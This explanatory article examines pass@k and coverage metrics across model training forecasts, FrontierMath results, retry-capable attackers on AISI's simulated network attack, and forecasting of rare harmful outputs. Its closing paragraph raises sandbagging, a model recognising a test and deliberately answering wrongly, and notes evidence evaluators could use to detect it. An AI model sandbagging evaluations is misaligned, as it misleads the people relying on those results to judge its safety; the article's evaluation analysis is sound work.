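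Low coverage does not always mean the model is too weak. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), a base model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@256 of 63.3%, but 21.6% of its samples exceeded the response length limit, compared with 1.2% after reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the limit was holding coverage down. Adding instructions on how to approach the problems also changed coverage, raising pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% for an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model but lowering it from 63.3% to 55.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

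*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. The researchers drew 1,024 samples per HumanEval problem from one such model, LLaDA-Instruct, both when it had to write from left to right and when it could choose the order. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing from left to right, and 0.6% only when choosing the order. With a single attempt, letting the model choose the order often worked as well or better.

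Ni and colleagues explain that a model free to choose the order in which it writes words puts off uncertain ones such as "therefore", where the reasoning could go in several directions. By the time it returns to them, the text it has already written leaves only one direction open. A team that measured coverage only with free order might have replaced a model that needed a different setting.

For a multi-step agent, pass@k does not show where the failed runs went wrong. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) records which checkpoints security agents reach in each run. A missed checkpoint can have several causes, so the study removes one suspected obstacle and tests whether the agent gets further. When the study repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7, the earlier explanation no longer held. Two models with the same success rate can fail for different reasons, so developers need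 to repeat the diagnosis when they change models.

### Predicting what training will achieve

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model samples, so many researchers use a base model's pass@k to predict how well it will do after training. Relatedly, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that training with a checker beats imitating worked solutions if the base model's attempts vary and a reasonable share of them score somewhat above its average.

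Several experiments support the prediction. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved at different stages of its initial training. Copies with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterward, though this could be because later copies are better at everything. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes more direct evidence from experiments that varied the initial training data. Reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on whatever patterns of behavior those data had produced.

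Coverage can also help a team choose a checkpoint for reinforcement learning. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) reports that a model's coverage can get worse while its fit to the training data, the usual measure of pretraining, keeps improving. A team that chose by fit alone could therefore pick a worse checkpoint.

Models with equal coverage before reinforcement learning can still perform differently after it. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares a base model with a version that first learned from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers. Before reinforcement learning, the base model's pass@64 score was 80.37% and the other version's was 79.98%. Afterward, the base model averaged 51.90 on the final benchmarks and the other version averaged 59.18. *TailSFT* (2026) points to one reason that coverage is not enough to predict the outcome. Coverage determines how much a model can learn from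 a problem at the start, but practice on easier problems may later help with harder ones.

After training, a model can also fail on problems that the base model sometimes solved. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen base model solved one AIME 2024 question three times in 1,024 samples and another question once. After training on mathematics, it solved neither in 1,024 samples. Chance could explain part of this, since a model that succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts has a 37% probability of failing 1,024 times in a row. For a model that averages three successes in 1,024, the probability is 5%.

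In a larger comparison in the same paper, on 377 CodeContests problems, the base model solved 238 at least once and a version trained on mathematics and programming solved 228. The totals differ by only ten, but the trained model lost 22 problems and gained 12. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that even a rise in pass@k cannot show that a model kept its earlier abilities. The 12 gains also show that a model can fail on every sample before training and still solve the problem afterwards.

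Coverage can help predict the performance of larger models as well as trained ones. A small model and one ten times its size may both score zero with one attempt per problem, even if their true success rates are one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Enough samples would reveal the improvement. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a method called PassUntil samples extensively from smaller models to predict the performance of larger ones.

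### Did later models solve the same problems reliably?

FrontierMath results can test these forecasts across several generations of models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) reported that the best single run had solved 29% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's main set. Across all runs, at least one model had solved 165 of the problems, or 57%. Epoch AI suggested watching whether later gains came from problems already solved at least once, which would mean better reliability, or from problems that no model had solved.

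The analysis also estimated the gain from further sampling. Over 32 runs of GPT-5, each doubling of the number of runs produced a smaller gain than the one before.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

From this, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, and all the models together below 70%. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same set. A model could have reached that score by solving only problems that earlier runs had solved, but the score alone does not show which problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved.

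The results for Tier 4, the hardest set, are more informative because they include the number of newly solved problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems, four of them for the first time. Each of the other 11 had been solved in at least one earlier run. The previous best run scored 19%, or nine problems, so it missed at least two of those 11.

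GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, solving 18 problems, including one that no model had solved before. A different version of GPT-5.4 solved another new problem in ten extra runs, which brought the total ever solved to 20. Earlier models had therefore solved 18, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those but only one of the other 30, so past success predicted very well which problems the next model would solve.

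This does not show that training turned rare successes into reliable ones. The 18 problems may have been the easiest, in which case any better model would have solved them before the others. Many were also not rare successes by then, since GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 problems in one evaluation.

The 20 problems turned out to be a poor guide to what later models could solve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 98%, compared with 42% for all models combined by March. The figures come from different versions of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

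The corrections cannot explain the whole rise. In March, 28 problems remained unsolved. Even if all 19 corrected or removed problems were among them, the other nine were unchanged. A score of 98% on a set of this size means one miss, so Astra must have solved at least eight unchanged problems that no model had solved by March. OpenAI's role calls for caution, because it funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. In March, however, GPT-5.4 Pro did no better on those problems than on the ones that Epoch AI kept from OpenAI.

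### Attackers who can try again

An attacker often learns from the target whether an attempt worked. If failures have little consequence, the attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, so pass@k measures a real threat even though no selector is involved.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, a newer version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

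The standard pass@k estimator converts these counts into the chance that an attacker with several attempts would succeed at least once.

| Successes in the test | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 71% | 92% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 97% | 100% |

The newer model succeeds twice as often on one attempt, but the difference is much smaller for an attacker who can try five times. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%, so the improvement could be due to chance.

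The conversion also assumes that a failed attempt does not affect the next one. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* cautions that three successes out of ten tell only part of the story because of how the test environment worked. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failure puts an end to the attacks. An attacker who keeps trying for as long as possible will eventually succeed with probability

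p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the attacks | Eventual success, p = 30% | Eventual success, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 1% |

Pass@k with a large k is the relevant measure when failures have no consequences, because even a 1% success rate is then enough. If every failure is final, pass@1 is the relevant measure. Good detection protects much better against a model that rarely succeeds than against one that often does.

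Repeated attempts matter less when checking is slow or dangerous. Someone who asks a model for a hazardous laboratory procedure may need weeks, money and special materials to find out whether an answer works, and a wrong answer could injure them. One correct procedure among 100 would be of little use to someone who could not identify it. An expert who could recognize it by reading would benefit much more, so an evaluator has to consider who would check the answers.

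### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Millions of users will make far more attempts than a developer can run in advance. If a harmful behavior never appears in 300 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 cases.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) estimates pass@k for values of k much larger than the number of attempts sampled. A common method fits a straight line to pass@k at small k on logarithmic scales, then extends the line to larger k. This treats the points as independent measurements, although they all come from the same samples. The curve may also bend beyond the range that the samples cover.

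Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary among prompts. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each prompt. Under this method, a prompt with no successes in ten attempts can still have a small positive success rate. If they put the observed rate of zero into the pass@k formula, they would predict that the prompt never succeeds.

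The spread of success rates across prompts can change a forecast considerably. If every prompt had a 1% success rate, 100 attempts per prompt would produce at least one success on 63% of prompts. If the rates still averaged 1% but followed a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, pass@k would be k/(99 + k), so 100 attempts would succeed on 50% of prompts and 1,000 attempts on 91%.

At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the prompts with success rates near zero. Knowing whether a prompt succeeds 25% or 75% of the time adds little, because it should succeed within a few attempts either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore draw each new sample from the prompt with the fewest successes so far, choosing the least-sampled one if there is a tie. Their forecasts came much closer than those of the earlier methods to the results from 10,000 samples per problem. No such method can distinguish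 a prompt that never succeeds from one that succeeds too rarely to have done so yet, so the forecast still depends on the assumed curve.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers users who send many different prompts instead of repeating one. A few prompts may be much more likely to produce a harmful answer, and a small test will probably miss them. The method uses the riskiest prompts in the test to estimate how common even riskier ones are. It predicted how often prompts would exceed a chosen level of risk, even when none in the test did. The predictions depended heavily on the assumed shape of the extremes, and a common alternative, the log-normal distribution, led to severe underestimates.

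### Searching for one answer that people will check

A single success can be valuable even after many failures. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the first solution to one of its open mathematics problems from GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch AI's own later tests, three models could solve the problem at least some of the time. For mathematicians who want the solution, earlier failures matter only because they used up resources.

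Wrong answers also take up people's time. Brooker (2026) compares pass@k to rolling a 20-sided die, which has a 5% chance of showing a chosen number on any one roll but a 99.4% chance of showing it at least once in 100 rolls. He argues that people who use agents tolerate far fewer failures than pass@k allows.

Suppose that each candidate answer has a 2% chance of being right and that an expert reviews candidates until one is. This takes 50 reviews on average, or 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each, but about one search in 20 takes more than 148 reviews. The search is worthwhile if a success is worth more than the cost of generating and reviewing 50 candidates. That may be true of an open problem that experts have failed to solve for years, but not of a software fix that a programmer could write in two hours.

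A cheap automatic filter can reduce the number of candidates an expert has to review. If it keeps 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, about one in six of the remaining candidates is right, so the expert needs an average of 6.4 reviews per success instead of 50. The system has to generate slightly more candidates because the filter discards a tenth of the right ones. For formal proofs, a proof checker can do nearly all the reviewing.

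The average of 50 reviews also holds only if every problem is solvable. The same 2% could be the average of a 4% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. An expert cannot tell which problems are solvable and must decide when to give up. With a limit of 50 reviews per problem, the expert would solve 44% of the problems and need about 82 reviews per success. Pass@k at the planned limit gives the share of problems that the search would solve, but the number of reviews per success depends on how many go to problems without a right answer.

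### When pass@k is not an upper bound

Pass@k is an upper bound only for a selector that must return one of the same k samples and is graded by the same checker. A system that draws more samples, uses other settings or writes a new answer can do better, so pass@k is not always safe to report as an upper bound.

In an analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI ran the model 100 more times on each of ten problems it had failed in all 32 earlier runs, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI notes that this does not rule out a small chance of solving them. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will solve the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. It would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and all 132 attempts would fail 88% of the time.

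Feedback can make the same problem easy. If the system is told after each step whether it was right, and can repeat only the failed step, it needs an average of 20 step attempts to finish, which is as much work as two complete attempts. A system that receives feedback as it works can therefore exceed the pass@k of independent samples. In Ficek and colleagues' contest experiment, five rounds of feedback took the smaller model slightly past its oracle score for 200 programs.

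Success also depends on tools and computing budgets. Of the 165 FrontierMath problems that some model had solved by October 2025, 14 had been solved only by ChatGPT Agent, the one system in the comparison with web search. The Decoder reports that performance in AISI's network exercise was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker willing to pay for longer attempts might succeed more often than the test suggests.

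Thorough testing matters most when a developer treats a low score as evidence of safety. A pass@10 of zero means that ten attempts with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget failed. Before relying on that result, an evaluator should try stronger prompts, better tools, longer runs and feedback between attempts.

Even these efforts could fail if a model recognized the test and deliberately gave wrong answers. If it did so every time, drawing more samples would not help, and a statistical forecast based on those samples would be too low. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as whether brief training on similar tasks raises the score far more than expected from so little practice.
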